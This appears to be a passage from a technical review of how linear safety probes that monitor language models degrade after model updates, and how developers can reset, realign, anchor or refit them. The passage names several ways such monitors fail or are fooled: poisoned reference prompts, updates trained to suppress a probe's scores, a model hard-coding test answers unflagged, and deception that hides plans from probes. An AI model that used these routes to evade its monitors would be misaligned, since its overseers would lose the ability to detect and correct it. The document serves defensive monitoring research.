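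The two groups of updates in Shire and Kim's data also differ in prompt format, which weakens the comparison between them. The researchers used plain text throughout for most updates that began with a base model, even when the updated model was an assistant. For the later updates, they used each assistant's normal chat format. In three cases the format changed along with the weights. Llama-3.1's assistant, for instance, adds a standard introductory message that its predecessor did not have. A monitor might go wrong after such an update because the prompt is different, even if the model represents any given text as before.

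For these three updates, the failures also depended on which tokens the probe read. When Shire and Kim used the final position instead of an average over the user's message, two of the monitors had far fewer false alarms than before the update, and none had twice as many. They also chose the layer again for the final-position test, so the token position may not fully explain the difference.

What the model learns during fine-tuning also seems to matter. Shire and Kim trained copies of the same Mistral model for equal numbers of steps, one on general instructions and another on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety examples. Averaged over layers, the error in the false-alarm rate (on a logarithmic scale) was more than five times as large after safety training as after general training. At the worst layer, 25 steps of safety training raised the rate to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6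 times for general instructions. Further training reduced the error.

They suggest that safety training moved the representations of benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. If so, an update meant to make a model more careful could cause many false alarms in its monitor. However, they had only one training run for each condition, and their measurements don't establish the cause.

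Benign prompts that sound dangerous are a particular problem for fixed probes. After Mistral-7B was trained as an assistant, the monitor's flag rate on XSTest's safe prompts rose from 5% to 48% at one middle layer. Tsatsos found a similar rise using a logistic classifier's default threshold. The same probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

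A threshold can work poorly on new prompts even if the model stays the same. On the original base models, thresholds that Tsatsos chose to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A developer whose monitor becomes inaccurate in use should therefore check whether the prompts have changed before blaming a model update.

### What happens to the fourth premise

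The fourth premise was that a change that doesn't harm the system's performance can make a probe less accurate, with no sign of this in the system's behaviour. The measurements support this more strongly for the probe's operating point than for its AUROC. After many updates, including large ones, a probe at a well-chosen layer still ranked prompts about as well as before, but its threshold was much less reliable, especially when the update turned a base model into an assistant.

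The phrase "costs the system nothing" fits these experiments less well. Quantisation is the only update here that developers design to leave behaviour unchanged, and probes nearly always still worked after it. Most of the damage to probes came from fine-tuning and post-training, which people use to change what a model does. The experiments do show that a probe can stop detecting a property that the model still represents, but the researchers did not measure whether the model's later layers had adapted to a new code for it.

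Developers can use stored benign prompts to detect when an update has changed a monitor's false-alarm rate, which the model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. Shire and Kim ran such prompts through each updated model and estimated each monitor's new rate from the mean and spread of its scores. This identified 92% of the monitors whose rate had doubled or halved, across all the layers they tested in their first group of updates, and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 2%. The stored prompts require no new labels, but developers still need labelled harmful prompts to measure how many the monitor now misses.

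Common measures of how much a model has changed are poor predictors of whether a fixed probe will still work. Tsatsos found no clear relation between rotation and accuracy. In the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, false alarms tripled even though a standard measure of similarity between the two models' activations was at least 0.99 out of 1 at every layer. Duan had more success predicting which probes would lose AUROC by combining facts about the monitor, the layer and the planned update, but recommends using these predictions only to decide which monitors to check first.

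These update experiments all used open models that are small by current standards. Shire and Kim's had at most 9 billion parameters, Duan's had 2 and 7 billion, and Tsatsos's largest had 32 billion. The results don't show whether larger models would keep their codes more or less stable.

The monitors also mostly read properties of the user's prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. Developers would like to use probes to monitor the model's own conduct too, including deception, and those probes may behave differently. In a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUROC fell after the updates by 0.030 for probes that read the prompt and by 0.082 for probes that read the model's response.

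## Whether gains in capability change representations more than routine updates do

The fifth premise is that gains in capability bring the changes that make fixed probes stale. The update experiments leave this open, because the researchers compared probes before and after an update without measuring how much more the updated model could do. A fair test would compare, for example, 1,000 training steps that teach a model nothing new with 1,000 steps that double its score in mathematics. If both disturb the model's probes equally, the damage comes from training itself and has little to do with capability. The maze experiment offers a small hint that this is the case, since the two mice that learned new cues showed about the same day-to-day drift as before.

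### What can change when a model improves

Suppose a probe detects requests about explosives. As in the earlier example, a typical request has the code h = (3, 1, 0), and the probe has w = (1, −1, 0) and b = 0.5, so the request scores 2.5, above the threshold of 1.5. Training that makes the model more capable could affect this probe in several ways.

The concept may stay in the model but move to new coordinates. If the first two numbers swap places, the probe's score falls to −1.5. The model still detects the request, and an engineer can refit the probe on the old labelled examples.

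Training may also change how the model applies a concept. For example, a probe might read whether the model regards its actions as cheating. If training teaches the model that a certain shortcut is acceptable, the probe will return a low score when the model takes it. The probe still reads the model's view correctly, but the developer can no longer infer from a low score that the model is following the developer's rules.

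The model may also form a new concept. Suppose the third number, which used to be 0 for every prompt, now rises to 4 when a request involves a new way of making explosives that the older model would not have understood. The probe gives this number no weight, so its score stays the same. If the weight were 0.3, the score would rise by 1.2, but that weight would be arbitrary because the third number never varied in the examples used to set the weights.

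| Change | What the fixed probe reads | Would refitting on the old examples help? |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, new coordinates | Part of the old signal, or none of it | Yes |
| Same concept, different use | The concept as before, though it no longer means what the developer thinks | Only if people relabel the examples |
| New concept | Nothing, or an accidental overlap | No, because the examples do not cover it |

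Of the three changes, only a move to new coordinates fits the argument's first four premises, in which a function stays the same while its code and readouts change together. The other two could still make a probe unreliable just after a gain in capability, without any drift or co-adaptation. The conclusion could therefore be true even if the fifth premise is false as stated.

A successor trained from scratch is a separate case, because its coordinates do not correspond to the old ones. Often the old probe can't even be applied, because the activations differ in size. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Tsatsos studied has 3,584 numbers in each activation, and the larger ones have 5,120. If the sizes match, the old weights apply to unrelated neurons, and the probe will usually do little better than guessing. Tsatsos cites a test from Anthropic in which directions for detecting deliberately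 sabotaged models worked across models with the same base, but not across different bases. An engineer has to fit a new probe even if the successor is less capable than the original, so this case can't show that capability causes the problem. A new base and greater capability often occur together, since developers train new base models largely to get more capable ones.

### Reinforcement learning

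In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use it to make models better at mathematics and coding, so it is a good setting for studying the changes that come with new ability.

Some measurements suggest that reinforcement learning hardly changes a model's representations. Tsatsos cites Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), who found that it updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. In a preliminary run, he also compared four base models with versions that other researchers had trained from them by reinforcement learning alone. The average cosine between a prompt's activations before and after this training was at least 0.9998, an angle of at most about 1°, and the old probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. In the same run, the cosines for the distilled models were between 0.79 and 0.96.

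These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A count of updated parameters treats a weight that changed by 0.0001 the same as one that changed by 1, and 5% of an 8-billion-parameter model is still 400 million weights. Tsatsos draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general, because testing a probe on a model that has barely changed cannot establish whether the probe still works after a larger change. He did not measure what abilities the new versions had gained, and he compared activations only on prompts about safety.

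A change can also matter to a probe even when the cosine stays close to 1. If an activation is 100 units long and the two classes lie 2 units apart, a sideways shift of 2 units leaves the cosine at 0.9998 but could move a prompt from one class to the other. This did not happen in Tsatsos's run, where the probe kept its accuracy.

#### What a small model learned from mathematics

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) provide more detailed evidence in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant on mathematics and saved a series of checkpoints. For each layer they studied, they fitted one sparse autoencoder to the combined activations of the original model and all the checkpoints, so each feature had the same direction in all of them.

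Average activation changed substantially for only about ten features. The largest change at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest at layer 6. The features that became stronger marked arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas and the beginnings of new steps, while some that marked the objects and units in a problem became weaker.

Much of the early improvement was in how answers were formatted. Under strict marking, an answer had to be correct and in the required format. When the researchers added the directions of the strengthened features to the original model's activations, its strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. After another 2,000 training steps, however, accuracy regardless of format had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers consider a modest gain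 in reasoning.

The timing of these changes fits poorly with the fifth premise. About 86% of the feature strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. The largest measured changes in the representation therefore came with the new format, before much of the new ability.

Du, Tang and colleagues also tested whether a related model had been unable to solve its newly solved problems before training. They took 29 school mathematics problems that the model solved only after reinforcement learning, and had the original version try each one 64 times. It solved all 29 at least once. A model that succeeds on one try in twenty has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 64, so the training seems to have turned rare successes into regular ones. Some of the original successes may have been lucky guesses, since the answers are single numbers. If most gains from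 reinforcement learning are of this kind, they require few new concepts, and there is less reason to expect existing representations to change.

This study may still underestimate the effect on a fixed probe. The researchers fitted their autoencoder partly to activations from the trained checkpoints, whereas a developer's probe would have seen only the original model. They also took their averages at the last token of the prompt, before the model started on a solution, so they could have missed changes that appear only while it reasons.

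#### A larger rotation

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) found a much larger change between Qwen3-0.6B and a public version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on school mathematics. The direction that separated mathematics problems from factual questions had an average cosine of only 0.45 (about 63°) between the two models, and 0.17 at the layer where it moved most. Newly fitted probes still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly in both models, so the distinction remained but its direction had changed.

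Nabi did not test the old direction on the new model, so the result doesn't show that a fixed probe would have failed. Suppose the two classes were six standard deviations apart. Under the equal-noise model used earlier, a rotation with a cosine of 0.45 would reduce the gap to 2.7 standard deviations, and the old probe's AUROC would still be about 0.97. This property was easy to detect, since a classifier based only on word counts reached 0.991. A probe for a less obvious property would tolerate much less rotation.

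The reported size of the rotation may also be unreliable. Nabi measured it with cosines computed from raw activations, and Tsatsos warns that a few very large coordinates can dominate such cosines. For one of Tsatsos's models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts. Nabi's evidence also comes from a single checkpoint of one very small model. Because Nabi did not train that checkpoint, it is unclear which part of its training moved the direction.

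#### Which stage of training moves the direction

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares four stages of training in two sizes of the Olmo model, using a probe that reads whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Developers want to know this because a model might behave better during tests. The researchers fitted the probe to the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after DPO (direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and the finished reasoning model.

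The probe directions for the three post-trained versions were almost identical, with cosines of at least 0.998, so the later stages barely moved the direction, whatever ability they added. The large change came with supervised fine-tuning, the first step away from the base model. The base model's direction differed from the other three by about 44° in the 7-billion-parameter model and 34° in the 32-billion one. Shire and Kim also found most of their failed thresholds at this first step. But supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to act as an assistant and may also improve its reasoning, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of a new role from those of a new ability.

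### Old concepts in new roles

Fine-tuning can also leave a model's concepts in place but change when they become active, which Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models and applied them unchanged to the corresponding assistants. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features and could use 100 of them at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the assistants' activations on conversations about 7% to 8% worse than the base models' activations on ordinary training text. Most of this difference came from the change of text, and only 2% to 3% came from the change of model. The base models' features were therefore nearly enough to describe the assistants' activations.

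But the two models often used different features for the same token. Galichin and colleagues examined the tokens for which the two models' activations differed most, roughly 13% to 17% of all tokens. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share about 18 to 67 of them.

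Because the researchers selected these tokens for their differences, the overlap on ordinary tokens is probably higher. A small change in activation can also push a feature out of the top 100 and lower the overlap, even if the feature's role is the same. In Gemma-2-2B, however, features relevant to monitoring differed clearly between the base model and the assistant. The researchers listed the 64 features in each model that responded most to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, and only 5 were on both lists. A probe built from the base model's list would therefore miss most of the features that best mark harmful requests in the assistant.

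At least one gain in ability seems to have reused an old concept in this way. Galichin and colleagues cite Ward and colleagues (2025), who found a direction in base models that induces backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Training on reasoning examples amplified this direction. Galichin and colleagues also cite work that found features specific to fine-tuned models, including some for tool use and apologies, so fine-tuning does not only reuse old concepts.

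#### Did the probe fail, or did the model change its view?

A change in how a model uses a representation is especially hard to interpret when the probe is meant to detect deception. In bigsnarfdude's coding example, a probe stopped firing on a model that hard-coded the expected answers in its programs and had come to treat this as acceptable.

Two things could explain why the probe does not flag the trick. The model may still represent the trick as deceptive, but along a direction that the old probe does not read. Or the model may no longer represent the trick as deceptive, in which case the probe's output correctly reflects that change. A developer would want an alarm in both cases, but refitting the probe on new examples of ordinary lies would help only in the first, because in the second the model would not represent the coding trick as similar to those lies.

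If an old deception probe misses a coding trick, a developer could find out why by running the probe on plain lies, such as false statements about the model's instructions. If the probe misses those too, the model probably represents deception differently now. If it still catches them, the model probably no longer represents the trick as deception. In that case the developer needs a probe for the conduct itself, trained on programs labeled by whether they contain answers copied from the tests.

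### New abilities during pretraining

A model gains most of its abilities during *pretraining*, when it starts from random weights and learns to predict text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed OLMo-2 1B through the first 36,000 steps of pretraining and fitted new probes at 37 checkpoints. One set of probes distinguished morally loaded sentences from neutral ones, for example "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Their average accuracy reached 94% by step 4,000 and then hardly changed.

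Reblitz-Richardson also measured how much random noise had to be added to the activations to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. This amount kept changing, falling from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, mostly because the activations became several times smaller. With each layer's activations rescaled to a standard size, the figures were 13.8 and 15.0, so the drop is little evidence that the codes became more fragile.

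Refitting hides a change of scale, because each new probe adjusts its weights to the activations it receives. With a fixed probe, if the code (3, 1, 0) from the earlier example shrank to a quarter of its size, the score would fall from 2.5 to 1.0 and the alarm would stop, although the ranking of prompts would stay the same. Reblitz-Richardson did not keep any probe fixed, so the study does not show how often this would happen.

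Reblitz-Richardson's study does give an example of a new concept. In a second set of sentences, the moral difference depended on context. One pair described a woman who lied to her parents, either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson trained each probe on three of the four sentence types and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost no key words with the others. Accuracy was about 55% at the start of pretraining, close to guessing. It passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. A classifier that used only the words reached about 60%.

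The probes for single loaded words had already passed 70% at step 1,000. If a developer had fitted a moral probe then and kept it, it would have been close to a detector of words like "betrayed". By step 9,000 the model could distinguish a kind lie from a cruel one, but the probe would not have been trained to detect that difference. It might still have detected it if the model encoded both distinctions along the same direction, but nobody tested this. The example also comes from a small model near the very start of its training, and an update to a finished model is unlikely to add new concepts at that rate.

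### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares described a more alarming kind of gain, the "sharp left turn", in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that an AI system's abilities will at some point begin to generalise far beyond its training, in many fields at once, but the properties that had made it safe will not. He mainly compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and the intelligence it produced also turned out to work for physics and engineering, but people did not come to value the number of their descendants above everything else.

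Soares was mainly concerned with a system's goals, but if he is right, monitoring would also become harder. Such a turn might quickly move the codes that an existing probe reads, give old concepts new roles and add entirely new concepts. In the self-healing model of the brain, a readout can follow a changing code only while most of its inputs are still correct, and a sudden general change might leave too few correct inputs.

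Quintin Pope disputed the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). He argues that most of what early humans learned was lost when they died, until culture allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations. Removing this bottleneck produced a sudden gain in capability. He argues that AI training has no comparable bottleneck to remove, so human history gives no reason to expect the same jump.

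The measurements above give some support to a more gradual picture. The small Qwen model mostly became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, and backtracking developed from a direction that already existed. But someone who shares Soares's concern can reply that these are the wrong gains to study, because they are weak evidence about a model that learns to do things it had never done in any earlier attempt. The OLMo model did learn new distinctions, over thousands of steps, but results from a billion-parameter model in early pretraining are a poor guide to a sudden gain in an advanced one.

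### The missing experiment

No published study appears to follow one fixed probe across a large, measured gain in capability. The closest is Tsatsos's test on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, since that training is meant to improve reasoning. He did not measure the gain, but he tested the same probes on ordinary instruction-tuned assistants made from the same base models, which allows a rough comparison. The old probes scored an average of 0.019 below newly fitted ones on the distilled models and 0.021 below on the assistants. So, for the one property and four model families tested, distillation did no more harm to the probes than instruction tuning did.

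A proper test would start with a single model and a set of fixed probes for different properties, including some of the model's own behavior. Researchers would train one copy on material that improves its scores in a subject such as mathematics, and another for the same number of steps on similar material it has already mastered. At each checkpoint, they would measure ability, the old probes' AUROC and operating points, and the accuracy of refitted probes. If the fifth premise is right, the old probes will degrade more in the copy that improves. If refitting restores their accuracy, the model has changed how it encodes the properties. If it doesn't, the model may be using the concept differently or may have lost it.

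Until someone runs such a test, the evidence better supports the view that the damage depends on what the training teaches. In Shire and Kim's comparison, for instance, safety training disturbed a monitor far more than general instruction training did. An update that adds no ability can therefore ruin a monitor, and a developer who rechecks probes only after a jump in capability would miss the damage.

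## Refitting or realigning a monitor after each change

If an update to a model damages a monitor, a developer can repair the monitor without changing the model. Repair methods differ in what they keep from the old monitor and what data they need.

| Repair | What stays the same | What changes | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | The probe's weights | The threshold | Benign prompts |
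| Realign | The weights and threshold | A map turns new activations into old ones | Unlabelled prompts, run through both models |
| Use anchors | The weights, which apply to distances from anchor examples | Nothing, or the anchors' activations | The anchor examples |
| Refit | The labelled examples | The weights and threshold | Labels |

### Resetting the threshold

Shire and Kim stored 1,000 benign prompts, ran them through each updated model and set the new threshold near the tenth-highest score, so that about 1% of benign prompts would raise an alarm. This takes one pass through the model and no new labels. In nine of the cells that began with a base model, the new threshold brought the false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

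Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. After the Mistral update that raised false alarms to 15%, the monitor with its new threshold caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The apparent gain in detection had therefore come from flagging more prompts, harmful or not. For the other models, detection after the reset was close to its old level or higher.

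The stored prompts also have to resemble the ones the monitor will see. Shire and Kim note that *The base case* tested a similar reset and found that benign prompts from a different population left the false-alarm rate off target.

A developer without suitable stored prompts might use live traffic and set the threshold to flag the same share of prompts as before. This works only if the share of harmful prompts stays the same. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the monitor flags 4 of them along with 10 benign ones. If the next 1,000 prompts include 50 harmful ones, the monitor will still flag 14 prompts, of which 11 might be harmful. It would then catch 22% of harmful prompts instead of 40%. Shire and Kim measured detection rates of 21% to 23% on one of their datasets when the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%.

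Stored prompts avoid this problem, but they have to be kept where an attacker can't alter them. If someone inserts ten harmful prompts that score higher than all the others into a set of 1,000, those ten raise the threshold above every benign prompt's score. In the experiments, the monitor then caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Benign prompts also can't reveal a loss of detection. Shire and Kim trained some updates to lower the probe's scores for one category of harmful prompts while leaving other scores almost unchanged. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts reduced detection by at least 10 percentage points, even after a threshold reset. Neither the AUROC check nor the check on benign scores flagged these attempts. A secret set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category exposed them, but the researchers designed that check after seeing the results.

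### Realigning the activations

To realign a probe, an engineer takes the old activation h and the new activation h′ for each unlabelled prompt, and looks for a matrix M and a constant vector c such that

Mh′ + c ≈ h

and the monitor's score becomes w·(Mh′ + c) + b. M goes from the new code to the old one, the opposite direction from the matrix A in the earlier derivation.

The least-squares version chooses the M and c that minimize the total squared error. M usually has millions of entries, far more than 1,000 prompts can determine, so engineers often use ridge regression, which penalizes large entries. The orthogonal version, known as Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections, so it cannot correct stretching.

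Let H and H′ hold the old and new activations, with one prompt in each row and the averages already subtracted. The ridge solution is

M = HᵀH′(H′ᵀH′ + λI)⁻¹

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares. For the orthogonal solution, the engineer factors HᵀH′ into USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S only stretches, and then drops the stretch:

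M = UVᵀ.

#### A small example

Suppose four unlabelled prompts have these codes before and after an update.

| Prompt | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) |

The update has rotated the codes by 90° and doubled one direction. Both sets average to zero, so c = 0. The two matrices in the formulas are

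HᵀH′ = [0, 4; −2, 0] and H′ᵀH′ = [2, 0; 0, 8]

with a semicolon between rows. Least squares gives M = [0, ½; −1, 0], which turns a new code (p, q) into (q/2, −p). The orthogonal solution is M = [0, 1; −1, 0], which turns it into (q, −p).

We can try both on the probe used throughout, with w = (1, −1), b = 0.5 and a threshold of 1.5. A harmful request had the old code (3, 1) and scored 2.5. A harmless one had the old code (2, 1.5) and scored 1.0. Their new codes are (−1, 6) and (−1.5, 4).

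| Probe | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| New model, no repair | −6.5 | −5.0 |
| New model, least squares | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| New model, orthogonal | 5.5 | 3.0 |

Without a repair, the probe misses the harmful request and scores it below the harmless one. Least squares recovers both scores exactly, because these four prompts determine the map and contain no noise. The orthogonal map recovers the ranking but does not undo the stretch, so the probe now flags the harmless request.

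The engineer doesn't have to apply M every time the monitor runs. As shown earlier, a probe with weights Mᵀw gives the same score directly on the new code. In the least-squares case these weights are (1, 0.5), and the harmful request again scores −1 + 3 + 0.5 = 2.5. The same M can also repair every other linear probe at that layer.

#### What realignment restored

Duan fitted one map for each model, update and layer, and tested the maps on 216 combinations of monitor and update. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. This standard is generous, since a probe whose AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71.

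The recoveries were well above the required standard. The privacy monitor, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmful-request monitor also returned to slightly above its original level. Random rotations made the probes worse, as did maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations correctly.

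The submission that followed probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 and Qwen3 found less complete recovery. According to Shire and Kim, realignment without labels closed much of the gap to a refitted probe in that study, but sometimes levelled off below the refitted probe's performance or did worse than the old probe. Their own tests also found a problem that AUROC doesn't measure. They realigned 27 probes whose ranking was still good and kept the old threshold. The ranking stayed good, but the false-alarm rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the orthogonal map.

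The ridge penalty may explain part of this, because it tends to pull the mapped activations, and so the scores, towards their average. If the benign scores were normally distributed and their spread shrank by a fifth, a threshold set for 1% false alarms would give only about 0.2%. Shire and Kim tested predictions based on this explanation, with mixed results. Whatever the cause, a developer who realigns a probe should then measure the false-alarm rate, and can reset the threshold on the realigned scores.

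Realignment was much harder to sabotage than a threshold reset. Adding high-scoring harmful prompts, up to 1% of the fitting set, changed the false-alarm rate by a factor of two or more in only 5 of 162 tests. This is probably because the map depends on all the prompts in the set, while the threshold depends on the few with the highest scores.

A simpler repair updates only the average and spread of each number in the activation. It worked fairly well when half of the reference prompts were harmful, as in the probe's training set, but when the reference prompts came from ordinary traffic, it produced about 5 to 24 times the intended number of false alarms. The average of a half-harmful set lies midway between the harmful and benign classes. Ordinary traffic is mostly benign, so re-centring on it moves the typical benign prompt to that midpoint, much closer to the alarm threshold.

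### Describing activations by their distance from anchors

Bakker and Louizos, in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid a map between coordinates. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each activation by its angle to each anchor's activation:

angle = arccos(h·a / (‖h‖ ‖a‖))

where a is the anchor's activation and ‖h‖ is the length of h. With 300 anchors, the probe reads 300 angles, whatever the size of the model.

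If an update rotates every activation in the same way, none of these angles change. For example, the code (3, 1) lies 18.4° from an anchor at (1, 0) and 71.6° from one at (0, 1). A 90° rotation moves the code to (−1, 3) and the anchors to (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the angles are still 18.4° and 71.6°. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't change the angles either, but stretching only one direction usually does.

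Bakker and Louizos fitted probes on two Qwen models to detect unsafe requests, then fine-tuned the models on refusals. One kind of anchored probe joined the activations of six layers into one vector before measuring the angles, and another used one layer at a time. The table shows the range of average AUROC losses over four kinds of fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, six layers joined | Anchored, one layer |
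|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.033 to 0.042 | 0.040 to 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.001 to 0.012 | 0.065 to 0.130 |

The six-layer probes lasted much better, but it isn't clear that the anchors were the reason. On the larger model, single-layer anchored probes lost more than ordinary ones. The comparison didn't include an ordinary probe that read all six layers, so much of the benefit may have come from combining layers.

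The rotation argument doesn't explain the result either. It requires the engineer to run the anchors through the updated model, but these probes used the anchors' original activations. Updating the anchors roughly halved the losses of single-layer probes on the larger model, but it did not reliably help the six-layer probes and sometimes made them worse. The best version was therefore a more robust fixed probe.

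Anchors can also transfer a probe to a separately trained model whose coordinates have nothing in common with the original's. In tests among six models, probes for unsafe completions kept about 85% of their above-chance AUROC when the researchers used other models to choose the best source for each probe. The average AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. In the question-answering tests, ordinary probes moved between two models of the same size performed at chance.

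Some transfers failed even though the new model contained the relevant information. A transferred probe that predicted whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, almost the same as guessing, while a probe trained on that model scored 0.787. A developer therefore needs at least some labelled examples from the new model to check whether a transfer worked.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses adapters to connect each model to a shared activation space. Probes trained once in that space did almost as well as probes fitted separately to each model, including on a model added later. But the tests used equal numbers of examples from each class and no threshold tuning, so they don't show whether a monitor would keep a 1% false-alarm rate.

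### Refitting with labels

Training a new probe takes little compute, and the engineer can reuse the old labels if they describe the prompt, as Duan's do. Refitting is most useful when the old probe no longer ranks examples well, and in Duan's tests it typically recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. When the old probe still ranked examples about as well as before, as in most of Shire and Kim's updates, refitting typically changed the AUROC by less than 0.01.

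Old labels are less useful when the monitor reads the model's own behaviour. For example, an update can change whether the model will solve a problem, and therefore the correct label for that problem. Bakker and Louizos had each model write its own completions, which a separate safety model then labelled. On one dataset, only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' completions were unsafe, so 1,000 prompts would give 10 to 48 positive examples. As models behave better in ordinary tests, natural examples of the behaviour a monitor is supposed to catch become harder to collect.

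Developers can generate examples artificially instead. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe how Anthropic built the training set for its jailbreak probes. Claude models wrote about 70,000 prompts, half attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless, following a written constitution that defined permitted and restricted content. Developers can run a set like this through each new model without more labelling, but its labels are only as good as the constitution and the models that applied it.

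According to the same post, Anthropic might prefer a separate classifier because training the main model to do the job could have side effects on its performance and would make problems harder to patch. But Cunningham and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic refits its probes for each release. Shire and Kim cite a clearer account of routine maintenance from computer security, in which Berlin (2026) describes refitting a detector's calibration on benign scores at every release so that a given threshold keeps the same false-alarm rate. Berlin's refitting follows retraining of the detector itself, whereas a language-model probe is affected by changes in the model it reads.

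### When the old distinction is no longer enough

Realignment assumes that the new model still represents the old distinction, and that this distinction still matches what the developer wants to monitor. Engineers fit the map to reproduce the old model's activations from the new model's. If the map did this perfectly, the repaired monitor would give the same score as the old probe would give on the old model for the same text. Developers wouldn't have to run the old model, but the score would contain no information beyond what the old model represented.

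This may be good enough for a monitor that looks for addresses in prompts, but it is a more serious limit after a gain in capability. In the earlier example, a new way of making explosives showed up only in a number that the old model had always left at 0. Because that number does not help predict the old activations, fitting the map does not lead it to use that number. The realigned probe would therefore miss the new method, as the old model would have.

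The limit matters even more for probes that read a model's intentions. Suppose the new model has learned to plan several steps ahead and hide its plan. The old model would have no such plan when it read the same conversation, so the map would have no old activation to recover.

Refitting a probe can pick up a new concept only if the labelled examples include it and the information is available where the probe reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined authorship information in models before and after post-training. In four of six model families, on at least one collection of texts, probes worked less well at the final position after post-training, even when they were trained and tested on the same version of the model. A developer may therefore have to move the probe to other tokens as well as refit it.

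### What the labels teach

Refitting a monitor on wrong labels can fail even when the model has all the relevant information. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system might represent the theft internally because predicting the video correctly requires it, but a person watching the video would still see a diamond.

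To find out what the system knows, people could train a *reporter*, a second program that reads the system's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train it on cases where they were confident of the answer. A reporter that gives the answer matching what the system knows would do no better on those cases than one that gives the answer a person watching the video would give. The two disagree only when the person would be fooled, which is when people need the reporter.

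A refitted probe is a very simple reporter and can have the same problem. Suppose a model's code contains two numbers. The first is 1 if an action is harmful and −1 if it is harmless. The second is 2 if the action would look harmful to a reviewer and −2 if it would not. In the labelled examples, appearances match reality, so the codes are (1, 2) for harmful actions and (−1, −2) for harmless ones.

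A probe with weights (5, 0) uses only the real harm, and scores the two classes 5 and −5. A probe with weights (1, 2) gives the classes the same scores, but relies mainly on appearances. The usual penalty on large weights favours the second probe. Suppose a harmful action looks harmless and has the code (1, −2). The first probe scores it 5 and the second scores it 1 − 4 = −3, so the second probe misses it if the threshold is 0.

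More labels would not necessarily help. If the developer adds disguised harmful actions to the training set and reviewers label them harmless, a probe that detects real harm will be marked wrong on those examples, and training will push it further towards detecting whether actions look harmful. A more capable model may produce more actions that reviewers can't judge, so the labels could get worse after an update that increases capability, which is when a developer most wants a new probe.

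Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed several ways to favour the honest reporter and described cases in which each could fail. Their argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary probes usually learn to imitate reviewers. A linear probe can do so only if the model already represents something close to the reviewer's opinion in a form the probe can read. Developers can also test a probe on cases with a known answer, for instance by planting a well-hidden flaw in a program and checking whether the probe responds. A probe that passes such tests deserves more trust, though later deception may be of a kind the tests didn't cover.

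Training can correct a later layer in the model without a human reviewer, because the layer's error signal comes from the task. For example, a program with a bug can fail its tests even if no one noticed the bug. This advantage depends on how developers score the task. When the reward comes from human ratings, the later layers also learn from what people believe, and a mistake that persuades the raters goes uncorrected in those layers too.

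## Training the monitor and the model together

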